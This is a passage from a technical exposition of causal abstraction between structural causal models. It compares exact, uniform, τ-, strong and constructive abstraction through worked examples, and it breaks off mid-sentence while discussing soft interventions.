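The averaging theorem covers linear models with n causes W₁, …, Wₙ and m effects Z₁, …, Zₘ. The low-level equations are

- Wⱼ = Eⱼ for every cause
- Zᵢ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼWⱼ + Fᵢ for every effect

where A is a matrix of coefficients, with one row per effect and one column per cause. The allowed interventions are ∅, setting all the causes, setting all the effects, and setting all of both. The function τ keeps only the two averages, W̄ and Z̄. If every column of A adds up to the same number a, then the model

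- W̄ = Ē
- Z̄ = (an/m)·W̄ + F̄

is an exact transformation, where Ē and F̄ are distributed like the averages of the low-level noise terms.

To see where the coefficient comes from, add up the equations for the effects and divide by m. Each cause Wⱼ then appears with its column total, so

Z̄ = (1/m)·Σⱼ(Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ)·Wⱼ + F̄ = (a/m)·Σⱼ Wⱼ + F̄.

The sum of the causes is n times their average, so the coefficient is an/m. Beckers and Halpern give it correctly. The original paper and Weichwald's thesis give a/m, which is correct only if there is a single cause.

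For a small example, take two causes, two effects and no noise in the effects, with A = [[1, 3], [2, 0]]. This means that

- Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂
- Z₂ = 2W₁

Both columns add up to 3, so the coefficient is 3·2/2 = 3. Setting W to (1, 3) gives Z = (10, 2), and setting it to (2, 2) gives Z = (8, 4). In both cases W̄ is 2 and Z̄ is 6, as Z̄ = 3W̄ predicts. Using a/m as the coefficient would give Z̄ = 3 instead. The individual effects differ between the two interventions, but τ discards that difference.

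If we change the last entry of the matrix so that A = [[1, 3], [2, 1]] and Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂, the columns sum to 3 and 4. Setting W to (1, 3) then gives Z = (10, 5), which averages 7.5, while setting W to (2, 2) gives Z = (8, 6), which averages 7. Both interventions should become do(W̄ = 2), but no single prediction for Z̄ can be right for both.

Order preservation prevents ω from avoiding this problem by setting Z̄ directly. Because the effects have no noise here, ω could otherwise map the first intervention to do(W̄ = 2, Z̄ = 7.5) and the second to do(W̄ = 2, Z̄ = 7), and the high-level model would match without having to predict Z̄. But the list also includes the intervention that sets W to (1, 3) and both effects to 0. Its high-level version would have to extend do(W̄ = 2, Z̄ = 7.5) and so keep Z̄ at 7.5, while Z̄ is 0 in the low-level model. If the list contained no interventions on the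 effects, this argument would not apply, and this mapping would satisfy the definition. Beckers and Halpern later objected to such freedom in the choice of ω.

The theorem also depends on setting all the causes at once. If W₁ could be set alone, W̄ would still vary with W₂, and no hard intervention on W̄ would match. Beckers and Halpern give an example with the same restriction, in which 99 people vote on a proposition and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with three group totals, and the overall count with a variable for which side won. This is an exact transformation if the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements. Making the third voter vote in favour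 has no clear counterpart in the high-level model, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 people.

### Tolerating small errors

Exactness can fail for reasons unrelated to aggregation. Weichwald points out that if the low-level equations are nonlinear and the modeller considers only linear high-level models, there may be no exact transformation even when τ changes nothing. He therefore defines an approximate version that keeps the conditions on ω but no longer requires the distributions to be equal. Instead, for every allowed intervention i, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between τ(P_L^do(i)) and P_H^do(ω(i)) must be at most some number ε. This divergence measures the error from using one distribution in place of another.

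The choice of interventions matters just as much for this version. If the average noise F̄ in the failed example is normal with variance 1, a high-level model could predict that Z̄ is normal with mean 7.25 and variance 1 after do(W̄ = 2). Its divergence from each of the two low-level results, which have means of 7.5 and 7, is about 0.03. But W = (102, −98) also has an average of 2, and it gives Z̄ a mean of −43. If the causes can take any real values, no finite ε bounds the errors.

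## Why was exact transformation judged too permissive?

Every abstraction ignores some differences between two models, so a definition of abstraction must specify which differences are inessential. Beckers and Halpern grant that this depends partly on the application, but they argue that exact transformation treats far too many differences as inessential. They give three pairs of models in which one is an exact transformation of the other but clearly not a simplified description of it. To exclude such cases, they add conditions that lead to a stricter relation called τ-abstraction.

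### Differences hidden by the distribution

In one of their examples, the two models are unrelated. Let A be the gas grill model, for instance, and B a model of a national economy. Each model has one context with probability 1, so A is always in some state a and B in some state b. The only allowed intervention is the empty one, ∅. If τ maps every state of A to b, the pushforward of A's distribution gives b probability 1, just as B's own distribution does, so B is an exact transformation of A. Similarly, a map that sends every state of B to a makes A an exact transformation of B.

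Exact transformation was judged too permissive because its definition does not constrain what the high-level model does in contexts with probability zero. If few contexts have positive probability and few interventions are allowed, almost any high-level model satisfies the definition.

Two different causal models can also agree under every intervention only because of the distribution chosen. Suppose that half of the patients with some disease recover only if they take a drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. Let X record whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and N the patient's type, with N = 1 for those who need the drug to recover. In this model, Y = 1 exactly when X = N. In a rival model, the drug does nothing and Y = N. Both models predict that 50% of patients recover if everyone takes the drug and 50% if nobody does. The rival is an exact transformation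 of the original, with τ and ω as identity maps. But if 60% of the patients had N = 1, the original model would predict 60% recovery if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did, while the rival would still predict no difference.

### Uniform transformations

Beckers and Halpern therefore define H as a uniform transformation of L, for given τ and ω, if for every distribution over L's contexts, some distribution over H's contexts makes H an exact transformation of L. The drug models fail this test because, if every patient has N = 1, recovery is certain with the drug and impossible without it, and no distribution over N in the rival model can reproduce both results.

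The change also affects how models represent correlations. Rubenstein and colleagues give each endogenous variable its own exogenous variable, so two variables with a common unmodelled cause are correlated only through the distribution over these exogenous variables. Beckers and Halpern prove that any probabilistic model can be put in this form by giving each variable its own copy of the whole context and assigning probability zero to cases where the copies differ. But a definition that covers all distributions also covers those in which the copies differ, so Beckers and Halpern let several variables share an exogenous variable instead.

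Their main theorem about uniform transformations removes probability altogether. It states that H is a uniform transformation of L if and only if there is a function τ_U from L's contexts to H's contexts such that

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

They call such a τ_U compatible with τ. The equation is the context-by-context demand that Méloux and colleagues call counterfactual consistency.

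One direction of the proof starts with a compatible τ_U and any distribution over L's contexts, and uses the pushforward of that distribution under τ_U as the distribution for H. Each context u then contributes its probability to τ_U(u), where H reaches the state that τ assigns to L's result in u. Adding up the probabilities gives matching distributions for every allowed intervention.

For the converse, suppose that H is a uniform transformation of L, and pick a context u of L. A matching high-level distribution must exist even when u has probability 1. L's result under each allowed intervention i is then certain, so for each i the high-level distribution must give probability 1 to the set of contexts where H's result under ω(i) is τ(L(u, i)). If the allowed interventions are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then the set of contexts common to all these sets also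 has probability 1. It therefore contains at least one context, and τ_U(u) can be any context in it.

Beckers and Halpern state the theorem without requiring the set of interventions to be countable, but this step needs that condition. Suppose that in both models X is 0 unless an intervention sets it to another number between 0 and 1. In L, Y is always 0. In H, Y is 1 if X exactly equals U, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. For any given x, the probability that U equals x is zero, so the two models' distributions match under every do(X = x). Yet no single context of H matches L under every intervention, because if U = u, do(X = u) makes Y equal to 1.

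Uniform transformation does not exclude the pair of grill and economy models, although Beckers and Halpern say it does. This follows from their own theorem, because the function that sends every context of the grill model to the economy model's one chosen context is compatible with the constant τ. A later requirement, that τ be surjective, does exclude the pair.

### Differences hidden by the choice of ω

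Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples has two binary variables in each model. In the linked model, X2 copies X1:

- X1 = U1
- X2 = X1

In the independent model, each variable has its own input:

- X1 = U1
- X2 = U2

The linked model allows only do(X1 = 0) and do(X1 = 1), and the independent model allows only do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) and do(X1 = 1, X2 = 1). Let τ be the identity, and let ω match do(X1 = x) with do(X1 = x, X2 = x). Under these interventions, both variables equal x in both models in every context, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. But X1 affects X2 only in the linked model, and Beckers and Halpern expect that two different models should not be abstractions of each other.

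The example depends partly on leaving the empty intervention ∅ off both models' lists of allowed interventions. If both models allowed ∅, the linked model could no longer be a uniform transformation of the independent one, because the linked model has no context in which X1 and X2 differ without an intervention. The independent model could still count as a high-level version of the linked model, though, because ω sets X2 directly and so supplies the effect that the independent model's equations lack.

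Beckers and Halpern see a conflict between the two maps. If τ leaves every state as it is, there is no good reason for ω to turn do(X1 = 0) into something else. They therefore let τ determine ω. An intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others open, so one can identify it with the set of states that have the fixed values. For a set V of endogenous variables and values x for some of them, this restriction set is

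Rst(V, x) = {v : v is a state of V that agrees with x}.

The map ω_τ then compares restriction sets at the two levels. With V_L and V_H for the endogenous variables of L and H,

ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) if τ(Rst(V_L, x)) = Rst(V_H, y).

Here τ(Rst(V_L, x)) is the set of high-level states that τ maps the states in Rst(V_L, x) to. At most one such high-level intervention exists, as long as every high-level variable has at least two possible values. If none exists, ω_τ is undefined for do(X = x).

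In the example with two causes and their sum, X1 and X2 are binary, Y ranges over 0, 1 and 2, and τ(x1, x2, y) = (x1 + x2, y).

| Low-level intervention | High-level states that τ returns | Value of ω_τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | any S, any Y | ∅ |
| do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) | S = 1, any Y | do(S = 1) |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) | S = 1, any Y | do(S = 1) |
| do(X1 = 1) | S = 1 or 2, any Y | undefined |
| do(Y = 2) | any S, Y = 2 | do(Y = 2) |

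The intervention do(X1 = 1) has no counterpart because a high-level intervention either fixes S at one value or leaves all three open.

The restriction sets include states that the equations would never produce, such as X1 = 1, X2 = 0, Y = 2, because ω_τ is meant to depend only on τ and the variables' possible values. Changing the low-level equation to Y = 2·X1 + X2 (and including 3 among Y's possible values) therefore leaves ω_τ unchanged. The intervention do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) still maps to do(S = 1), and a modeller can't make the failed abstraction work by mapping that intervention to do(S = 1, Y = 2). Similarly, in the averaging example, setting the causes to (1, 3) must map to do(W̄ = 2), without also setting Z̄.

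That ω_τ is defined for an intervention doesn't guarantee that the models agree about it. Suppose that there are two real-valued causes, and someone sets only W₁ to 3. The average W̄ can still take any value, because W₂ is free, so ω_τ sends this intervention to ∅. But if both causes would otherwise have been 0, the average changes from 0 to 1.5, which is not what doing nothing produces in H. The modeller has to leave such interventions off the list. (Beckers and Halpern write that in this example ω_τ is defined only for the interventions that Rubenstein and colleagues allow, which overlooks this case.)

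### A high-level model with extra detail

Fixing ω still leaves a problem with τ. We can enlarge any model, such as the gas grill, by adding a binary variable X* that has its own input U* and is a parent of every other endogenous variable. The old equations all hold when X* = 1, but they can be replaced by anything when X* = 0, so the meat might cook only when there is no flame. The allowed interventions stay the same, and none of them sets X*.

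Now suppose the original grill model is L and the larger model is H, with τ adding X* = 1 to every state and τ_U adding U* = 1 to every context. H then behaves exactly like L in every context that τ_U maps to, so H is a uniform transformation of L. This reverses abstraction, because H contains possibilities that have no counterpart in L.

Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state comes from at least one low-level state. The larger model fails this requirement because no low-level state gives X* = 0. The grill and economy examples also fail it, because a constant τ reaches only one high-level state. Lorenz and Tull regard surjectivity as essential to any abstraction relation, causal or not.

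### τ-abstraction

The conditions together define τ-abstraction. With their lists of allowed interventions, H is a τ-abstraction of L if

- τ is surjective;
- there is a surjective τ_U that is compatible with τ, with ω_τ as the map of interventions;
- H's allowed interventions are exactly those that ω_τ returns for L's allowed interventions.

The lesson of X* also applies to contexts, so τ_U must be surjective. Otherwise, H could have contexts outside the image of τ_U in which its equations give arbitrary results. *Neural Causal Abstractions* treats this requirement as unimportant in practice, because the exogenous variables are unobserved and a model's contexts cannot be inferred from its predictions.

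Every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation, and therefore an exact transformation once L has a distribution and H has the matching one. The compatible τ_U gives the required match by the easy direction of the theorem, which holds for any number of interventions. The definition of ω_τ also guarantees the two conditions that Rubenstein and colleagues had to impose on ω, surjectivity and order preservation. It is surjective because H's list contains only the interventions that ω_τ returns. It preserves order because, if j extends i, every state that agrees with j also agrees with i, so the restriction set of j lies inside that of i. Applying τ preserves this inclusion, so ω_τ(j) extends ω_τ(i).

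The linked and independent models are not τ-abstractions of each other. Since τ is the identity, ω_τ is too, and it sends do(X1 = 0) to do(X1 = 0), which is not an allowed intervention in the independent model. Allowing do(X1 = 0) and do(X1 = 1) there would not make either model a τ-abstraction of the other, because X2 changes with X1 in the linked model but not in the independent one. The averaging and voting examples are τ-abstractions, so the stricter definition keeps the intended cases. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) later extended the definition beyond hard interventions.

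The definition still admits some odd pairs of models. Suppose L has the equations X = U and Y = X, H has Y = U and X = Y, and both allow only the empty intervention ∅. In every context, both variables equal U in both models. Each model is therefore a τ-abstraction of the other, with the identity for τ and τ_U, even though X causes Y in L and Y causes X in H. Adding do(X = 1) to the allowed interventions of both models would expose the difference. So two different models can still be abstractions of each other if the modeller allows too few interventions. Beckers and Halpern next define strong and constructive abstraction, which do not leave that choice to the modeller.

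A τ-abstraction also doesn't have to be simpler than the original model. In an example from *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), the low-level model has one variable with the values 1 to 4, and the high-level model has two binary variables. The map τ sends 1 to (0, 0), 2 to (0, 1), 3 to (1, 0) and 4 to (1, 1), and ω_τ turns do(X1 = 3) into do(Y1 = 1, Y2 = 0). All the conditions hold, even though the high-level model has more variables and τ discards no information. Because τ must be surjective, the high-level model can't have more states than the low-level model, but it can have just as many.

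### What the objections establish

Rubenstein and colleagues said that if one model is an exact transformation of another, both can sensibly be thought of as causal models of the same system. The grill and economy examples refute this as a general claim. But Rubenstein and colleagues' main conclusion is that if two such models do describe the same system, they agree under the allowed interventions, and none of the counterexamples affects this. Beckers and Halpern themselves write that the linked and independent models pose no problem if one considers only the allowed interventions.

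The choice between the definitions therefore depends on what the high-level model is for. In the drug example, a health service that wants to forecast total recoveries can use the model in which the drug does nothing, if the mix of patients stays the same. A doctor deciding whether to treat a particular patient can't use it, and neither can a health service in a country with a different mix. Both need the high-level and low-level models to agree in every context, which only the uniform version provides.

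Some later authors avoid hidden differences by changing the kind of model. Lorenz and Tull assume that no variable is fundamentally hidden, so they can consider interventions on any variable that is not an input. They argue that this makes the objection about fine-tuned distributions inapplicable to their definitions. In *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf argue that the criticism doesn't apply to their own framework. Schölkopf also co-wrote the original definition. A causal space specifies the effects of interventions separately from the observational distribution, and their definition requires agreement on all interventions that set whole groups of variables. They call the hiding of differences an artefact of SCMs, where the exogenous distribution determines both the observations and the effects of interventions.

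This reply works only if one accepts Buchholz and colleagues' view of what a causal model contains. When half of the patients are of each type, the two drug models give the same causal space for X and Y. Buchholz and colleagues can say that there is no difference left to hide, but the doctor would still want to know which model is right.

Beckers and Halpern also think that the weaker relations suit some applications better, and that more work is needed to find out which relation suits which application. In a 2019 follow-up, *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern call exact transformation "arguably too flexible" and build on τ-abstraction instead, but add that their definitions would work equally well with the less restrictive notions. In 2026, Lorenz and Tull still saw no consensus on which notion suits which situation.

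## When does each high-level variable stand for its own group of low-level variables?

Whether H is a τ-abstraction of L depends on which interventions the modeller allows. Beckers and Halpern remove this choice in a stricter relation called strong τ-abstraction, which includes as many interventions as τ permits. It relies on ω_τ, the map of interventions that τ determines, which is undefined for some low-level interventions. H is a strong τ-abstraction of L if it meets two conditions:

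- Matching: every hard intervention on H is ω_τ(i) for some hard intervention i on L.
- Agreement: H is a τ-abstraction of L when the allowed low-level interventions are all those for which ω_τ is defined.

This rules out the earlier pair of models in which X causes Y in one and Y causes X in the other. If τ is the identity, do(X = 1) is now on the list automatically, and it changes Y in only one of them.

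### Low-level variables that count twice

Three cases from Beckers and Halpern show what the two conditions exclude. In one of them, the low-level model describes an object above the ground by its speed, height and mass, each of which copies its own input. The high-level model has only the object's kinetic and potential energy, again with one input each. The map τ uses the standard formulas:

- K = ½ × Mass × Speed²
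- P = 9.81 × Mass × Height

Setting the speed to 2 and the mass to 1 fixes K at 2 but does not fix P, which also depends on the height. So ω_τ translates this intervention to do(K = 2). Setting the speed to 1 and the mass to 4 also translates to do(K = 2). But if the object is at a height of 1, P is 9.81 after the first intervention and 39.24 after the second. The high-level model can give only one value for P after do(K = 2), so agreement fails.

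Beckers and Halpern show the failure with an even simpler intervention, which sets only the mass. Since the speed and height can still produce any energies, ω_τ translates this intervention to the empty intervention ∅, yet changing the mass changes both energies. The example doesn't violate matching, although they say it does, because one can match any value of K by setting the speed and mass, and any value of P by setting the height and mass. The high-level model is still a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are ∅ and those that set all three low-level variables. It can then predict the effect of setting both energies, but not of setting just one.

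In another case, matching fails. The low-level model is a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white according to its own input. The high-level variable Top counts the black pixels in the top half of the grid, and Left counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Beckers and Halpern therefore leave pairs such as Top = 5000, Left = 0 out of the high-level states, since τ would otherwise not be surjective. (Their general definition makes no provision for this, because it treats every combination of values as a state.)

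To fix Top at 2,000, an intervention has to set every pixel in the top half, including the top-left quarter. Only the 2,500 pixels in the bottom-left quarter can then change Left, so Left can take only 2,501 values. But do(Top = 2000) has to allow Left to take any value from 0 to 4,500, so no low-level intervention matches it. The same is true for every value of Top except 0 and 5,000. If the allowed interventions set both halves at once or do nothing, the high-level model is a τ-abstraction, but not a strong one.

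Beckers and Halpern point out that a single variable counting the black pixels in the top and left halves together would give a strong abstraction. A modeller who needs both counts could instead use three variables that count the black pixels in the top-left, top-right and bottom-left quarters. Top and Left are then each the sum of two of these counts, and an intervention can set any one of the three without changing the others.

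The last case has three bits, X1, X2 and X3, each with its own input. The high-level variables Y1 and Y2 also have one input each, and τ computes them as follows:

- Y1 = 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and 0 otherwise
- Y2 = 1 if X2 or X3 is 1, and 0 otherwise

Every high-level intervention has a match. For example, do(X1 = 0, X3 = 0) translates to do(Y1 = 0). But do(X3 = 0) translates to the empty intervention ∅, because X1 and X2 can still produce all four combinations of Y1 and Y2. In the context where only X3 is 1, both high-level variables are 1 without intervention and 0 after do(X3 = 0). The high-level model can't give both results under ∅, so agreement fails. Beckers and Halpern obtain a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that include X3 = 0, which excludes ∅. Under the allowed interventions, Y1 equals X1 and Y2 equals X2.

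### One group for each variable

In all three cases, part of the low-level model contributes to two high-level variables: the mass, the top-left quarter of the grid, and X3. Constructive abstraction forbids this. Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be the variables of H. Beckers and Halpern call H a constructive τ-abstraction of L if it is a strong τ-abstraction and L's endogenous variables can be divided into

- a non-empty group Zᵢ for each high-level variable Yᵢ, and
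- a group of discarded variables, which may be empty,

such that τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ), where each τᵢ computes Yᵢ from the variables in Zᵢ alone. Xia and Bareinboim still used this definition in 2025.

The example with two causes and their sum is constructive. X1 and X2 form the group for S, and the low-level Y forms a group by itself. The voting example also has separate groups, as Lorenz and Tull explain. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice.

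When the groups are separate, every high-level intervention automatically has a matching low-level one, so one only has to check agreement. To match do(Yᵢ = y), one sets all the variables in Zᵢ to values that τᵢ maps to y. This leaves the other groups free, so ω_τ translates the intervention to exactly do(Yᵢ = y).

However, agreement turns out to be stricter than Beckers and Halpern seem to have intended. It applies to every intervention for which ω_τ is defined, and this can include interventions on part of a group or on discarded variables. Two earlier examples fail for this reason:

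- In the averaging example, setting a single cause translates to ∅ but usually changes the average.
- If we remove Gas level from the grill model, do(Gas level = 1) translates to ∅, because τ ignores the gas level. But this intervention can change the flame.

Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes two of the simplifications that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed, although Beckers and Halpern describe them as constructive.

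Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the map of interventions from the groups. They call the grouping, together with a surjective function from each group's values to the values of its high-level variable, an alignment. (The functions may be partial, so some low-level values can lack a high-level counterpart.) An alignment determines τ, which applies each function to its own group. It also determines ω, which is defined only for interventions that set whole groups and no discarded variables. H is then a constructive abstraction of L if

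τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i on which ω is defined.

Here L_i is the model L after intervention i, and Solve gives the set of all solutions to a model's equations. This is the deterministic version of interventional consistency that Geiger and colleagues use for exact transformations, and it also covers models with several solutions or none. The averaging example and the shortened grill model both satisfy it, because the list no longer includes the interventions that caused problems.

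### Discarding, bundling and merging

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a sequence of three simpler ones:

- Marginalisation removes the discarded variables and leaves the others as they are.
- Variable merge bundles each group into a single variable, whose values are all the combinations of values in the group.
- Value merge replaces the values of each bundled variable by coarser ones.

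In the proof, these steps come directly from the alignment: removing the discarded group, bundling each of the other groups, and then applying each group's function to the bundled values. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the merging of values with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Crimson and scarlet have the same effect on the bird, so a model of its pecking can merge them into "red".

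The theorem concerns only the maps between the two sets of variables, so it doesn't guarantee that a consistent high-level model exists. But the decomposition helps show where an abstraction fails. Removing variables from an acyclic model always preserves consistency if nobody intervenes on them. Bundling does too, because it loses no information, although it can create feedback loops between the bundles. An abstraction of an acyclic model can therefore fail only when it merges values. In the version of the sum example with Y = 2·X1 + X2, the abstraction fails at the step that merges (1, 0) with (0, 1).

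Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the three steps on a small neural network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, X1 and X2. It uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged:

- Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)
- Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)
- Z = ½·(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

Y1 and Y2 add up to the gap between the inputs, and Y3 is the sum of the inputs. The gap plus the sum is twice the larger input, and Z is half of that, so Z is the maximum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the three middle variables are 2, 0 and 8, and Z is 5.

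Marginalisation removes Y3. Since Y3 always equals X1 + X2 unless someone intervenes on it, the equation for Z becomes

Z = ½·(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2).

Next, the variable merge combines Y1 and Y2 into one variable, Y* = (Y1, Y2). For the inputs 5 and 3, Y* has the value (2, 0). The equation for Z stays the same, except that it now takes both numbers from Y*.

For the value merge, Geiger and colleagues reduce Y* to a single bit that is meant to record whether X1 is the larger input. Z then equals X1 if the bit is 1, and X2 if the bit is 0. They define the bit as 1 when Y1 ≥ 0, but this is always true after a ReLU. The condition Y1 > 0 gives the intended bit. (If the inputs are equal, either value of the bit gives the right answer.)

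Even with this correction, the final model is not a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right maximum for every pair of inputs, but it mispredicts the effects of interventions on Y*. Suppose the inputs are 5 and 3, and someone sets Y* to (5, 0), its value for inputs 6 and 1. In the network, Z becomes ½·(5 + 0 + 5 + 3) = 6.5. But the bit is 1 for both (5, 0) and (2, 0), so the high-level model still predicts 5. No other equation for Z would fix this, because the network's Z is 5 for (2, 0) and 6.5 for (5, 0).

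A different value merge does work. If D = Y1 + Y2 replaces the bit, the high-level equations are

- D = |X1 − X2|
- Z = ½·(D + X1 + X2)

Any two values of Y* with the same sum have the same effect on Z, so merging them is harmless. Setting Y* to (5, 0) translates to do(D = 5), and the network and the model with D both give 6.5. According to the model with the bit, the network computes which number is larger and then selects it. According to the model with D, it adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the result. Both models match the network's output on every input, but only the one with D also matches it under the interventions.

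### Is every strong abstraction constructive?

Letting high-level variables share a low-level variable caused problems in all three of Beckers and Halpern's cases. They conjecture that this pattern is general and that every strong τ-abstraction is also constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions". They do not prove this or say what the conditions might be.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, offer two examples against the conjecture. In one, the low-level model has two real-valued variables, A and B, and the high-level variables are two concepts that correspond to perpendicular directions in the plane. If these directions don't lie along the axes, each concept depends on both A and B, as with P = A + B and Q = A − B. The two concepts then don't have separate groups of low-level variables, so the abstraction can't be constructive.

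But it isn't strong in Beckers and Halpern's sense either, because no low-level intervention matches do(P = 3). A match would have to hold A + B at 3 while leaving A − B free. Setting only A or only B fixes neither high-level variable, and setting both A and B fixes both. As in the pixel grid, an intervention can therefore set the two high-level variables together but not separately.

Englberger and Dhami's other example has three concepts, which correspond to three directions in the same plane. A and B determine the values of two of the concepts, and those two values determine the third, so most combinations of three values have no low-level counterpart. This means τ isn't surjective, so the example isn't even a τ-abstraction.

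Neither example refutes the conjecture as Beckers and Halpern stated it, but the example with two concepts counts against a broader version. Lorenz and Tull define a "strong causal abstraction" in which every hard intervention on H must have a match, but the matching low-level interventions don't have to be hard. One could then match do(P = 3) by changing A and B together, so that A + B becomes 3 and A − B keeps the value it would have had. They prove that every constructive abstraction is strong in this sense, and so are certain abstractions whose high-level variables depend on the same low-level variables. An abstraction can therefore be strong in this broader sense without being constructive.

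For Beckers and Halpern's own notion, the proviso about technical conditions turns out to be necessary. Take the example with three bits again, with the same τ, but suppose that all the variables in both models are 0 unless someone intervenes. There are 27 hard interventions on the three bits, including ∅, and ω_τ is defined for 24 of them. The two models agree on all 24. For instance, do(X3 = 0) no longer causes a problem, because X3 is 0 anyway. Every high-level intervention still has a match, so this is a strong τ-abstraction. But X3 still contributes to both Y1 and Y2, so it isn't a constructive one. (With another τ, which ignores X3, the same high-level model would be a constructive abstraction.)

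This example depends on the fact that the low-level variables never vary by themselves. The conjecture does hold if the low-level variables take every combination of values in some context and no variable in either model affects another. To see why, suppose that H is a strong τ-abstraction of L:

- By matching, each do(Yⱼ = y) has a low-level counterpart. By agreement, this counterpart leaves every other high-level variable unchanged in every context. So the other high-level variables can't depend on any of the low-level variables that it sets.
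- Now suppose that some low-level variable X contributes to two high-level variables. Then none of these counterparts can set X, because at least one other high-level variable depends on it.
- While X is held at any value c, one can therefore still reach every high-level state by carrying out the counterparts one after another. This means that ω_τ translates do(X = c) to ∅.
- By agreement, do(X = c) then never changes any high-level variable, whatever c is. So X doesn't contribute to any of them, which contradicts the assumption.

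Each low-level variable therefore contributes to at most one high-level variable, which gives the required groups. The argument doesn't extend directly to models in which variables affect each other, because setting one high-level variable may then change others. The conjecture needs some condition on how much the low-level variables vary, and with such a condition it is true in the simplest models.

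## Which interventions must the two models agree on?

The definitions require the two models to agree only on a list of allowed interventions, so the strength of the requirement depends on what the list includes. Rubenstein and colleagues intended it to contain the interventions that someone in the situation could carry out. Beckers and Halpern include whichever interventions the modeller cares about. Beckers and colleagues add a technical reason to leave some out, which is that many low-level interventions set a high-level variable only partly and so have no high-level counterpart.

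The definitions from the preceding sections compare as follows.

| Definition | Who chooses the allowed interventions? | How is ω fixed? | What must match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact transformation | The modeller, at both levels | Any surjective, order-preserving ω will do | Distributions, for one given distribution over contexts |
| Uniform transformation | The modeller, at both levels | Any surjective, order-preserving ω will do | Distributions, for every distribution over contexts (for countable lists, this means states in every context) |
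| τ-abstraction | The modeller, at the low level only; the high-level list follows | τ determines it | States in every context |
| Strong abstraction | Nobody: the low-level list has every hard intervention that ω_τ can translate, and the high-level list must have every hard intervention | τ determines it | States in every context |
| Constructive abstraction | Nobody, as for strong abstraction (in Geiger and colleagues' version, the low-level list has every intervention that sets whole groups) | τ determines it, group by group | States in every context |

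### One voter out of 99

Beckers and Halpern's voting example shows why the list of interventions matters. Its high-level model keeps the two advertisements, but replaces the 99 individual votes with the totals G1, G2 and G3 for three groups of 33 voters, and replaces the overall count with the winner.

Interventions on the advertisements cause no disagreement between the two models. In any given context, running an advertisement determines how each person votes. The votes add up to the group totals, and the totals determine the winner. The map ω_τ can also translate an intervention that sets all the votes in a group. For example, an intervention that sets all 33 votes in the first group, with 20 in favour, becomes do(G1 = 20).

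If someone makes the third voter vote in favour, G1 can still take any value from 1 to 33, so ω_τ is undefined, as it was for do(X1 = 1) in the sum example. The high-level model also lacks the information to predict the result, because the group totals don't show whether the third voter would have voted in favour anyway. If 49 people would have voted in favour without the intervention, it changes the outcome only if the third voter isn't one of them.

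### Changing an equation without fixing a value

Forcing one vote changes the equation for G1 to one plus the votes of the other 32 people, so G1 can still vary. This suggests allowing soft interventions at the high level. That would work in the voting example if the high-level contexts recorded how each voter responds to the advertisements, but not if they recorded only the totals.

In *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, Massidda, Geiger and colleagues extend τ-abstraction to soft interventions, provided that the new equation uses only variables that the old one used. They first adapt the restriction sets that Beckers and Halpern used to define ω_τ. The restriction set of a soft intervention contains every state in which the intervened variables have values that the new equations can produce. A suitable ω must satisfy two conditions for every allowed intervention i:

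- τ maps the restriction set of i onto the restriction set of ω(i).
- The two models agree in every context after i and ω(i).

If all the high-level interventions are hard, at most one ω meets these conditions. For example, suppose the low-level variables are integers and τ keeps only whether each is even or odd. A soft intervention that doubles the output of a variable's equation makes that variable always even, so it becomes the high-level hard intervention "set to even".

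When the high-level interventions may also be soft, ω is no longer automatically unique. A case with two variables shows why. In the low-level model, a light depends on the temperature of a room:

- Temperature = U, where U is 18, 19, 20 or 21
- Light = 1 if Temperature is at least 20, and 0 otherwise

Temperature can also be 22 or 23, but only if someone intervenes. The high-level model replaces the temperature by a band, which is cold (18–19), mild (20–21) or hot (22–23):

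- Band = V, where V is cold or mild
- Light = 1 if Band is mild or hot, and 0 otherwise

An electrician rewires the light so that it is on at 20 and 21 but off at 22 and 23. The obvious high-level counterpart makes Light equal to 1 only if Band is mild. But the room never gets hot by itself, so the rewired light behaves like the original in every context. The restriction sets are also the same, because both equations can produce 0 and 1. If the allowed interventions in each model are rewiring and doing nothing, ω could swap the two and still meet both conditions. Massidda and colleagues prove that ω is ambiguous whenever the high-level model allows two different equations for a variable that give the same results in every context and have the same set of possible values.

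To restore uniqueness, they require agreement even on states that never occur. Let F_i(x, u) be the result of computing each low-level equation once, after intervention i, from the values in state x and context u. Let G_j(y, v) be the same for the high-level model after intervention j. The new condition is

τ(F_i(x, u)) = G_ω(i)(τ(x), τ_U(u)) for every state x, every context u and every allowed i.

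When the temperature is 22, the rewired equation gives Light = 0, but the original high-level equation gives Light = 1 for a hot room. So ω can no longer map rewiring to doing nothing.

If each high-level variable depends on its own group of low-level variables, the condition also gives an explicit formula for ω. The new equation for a high-level variable Y is

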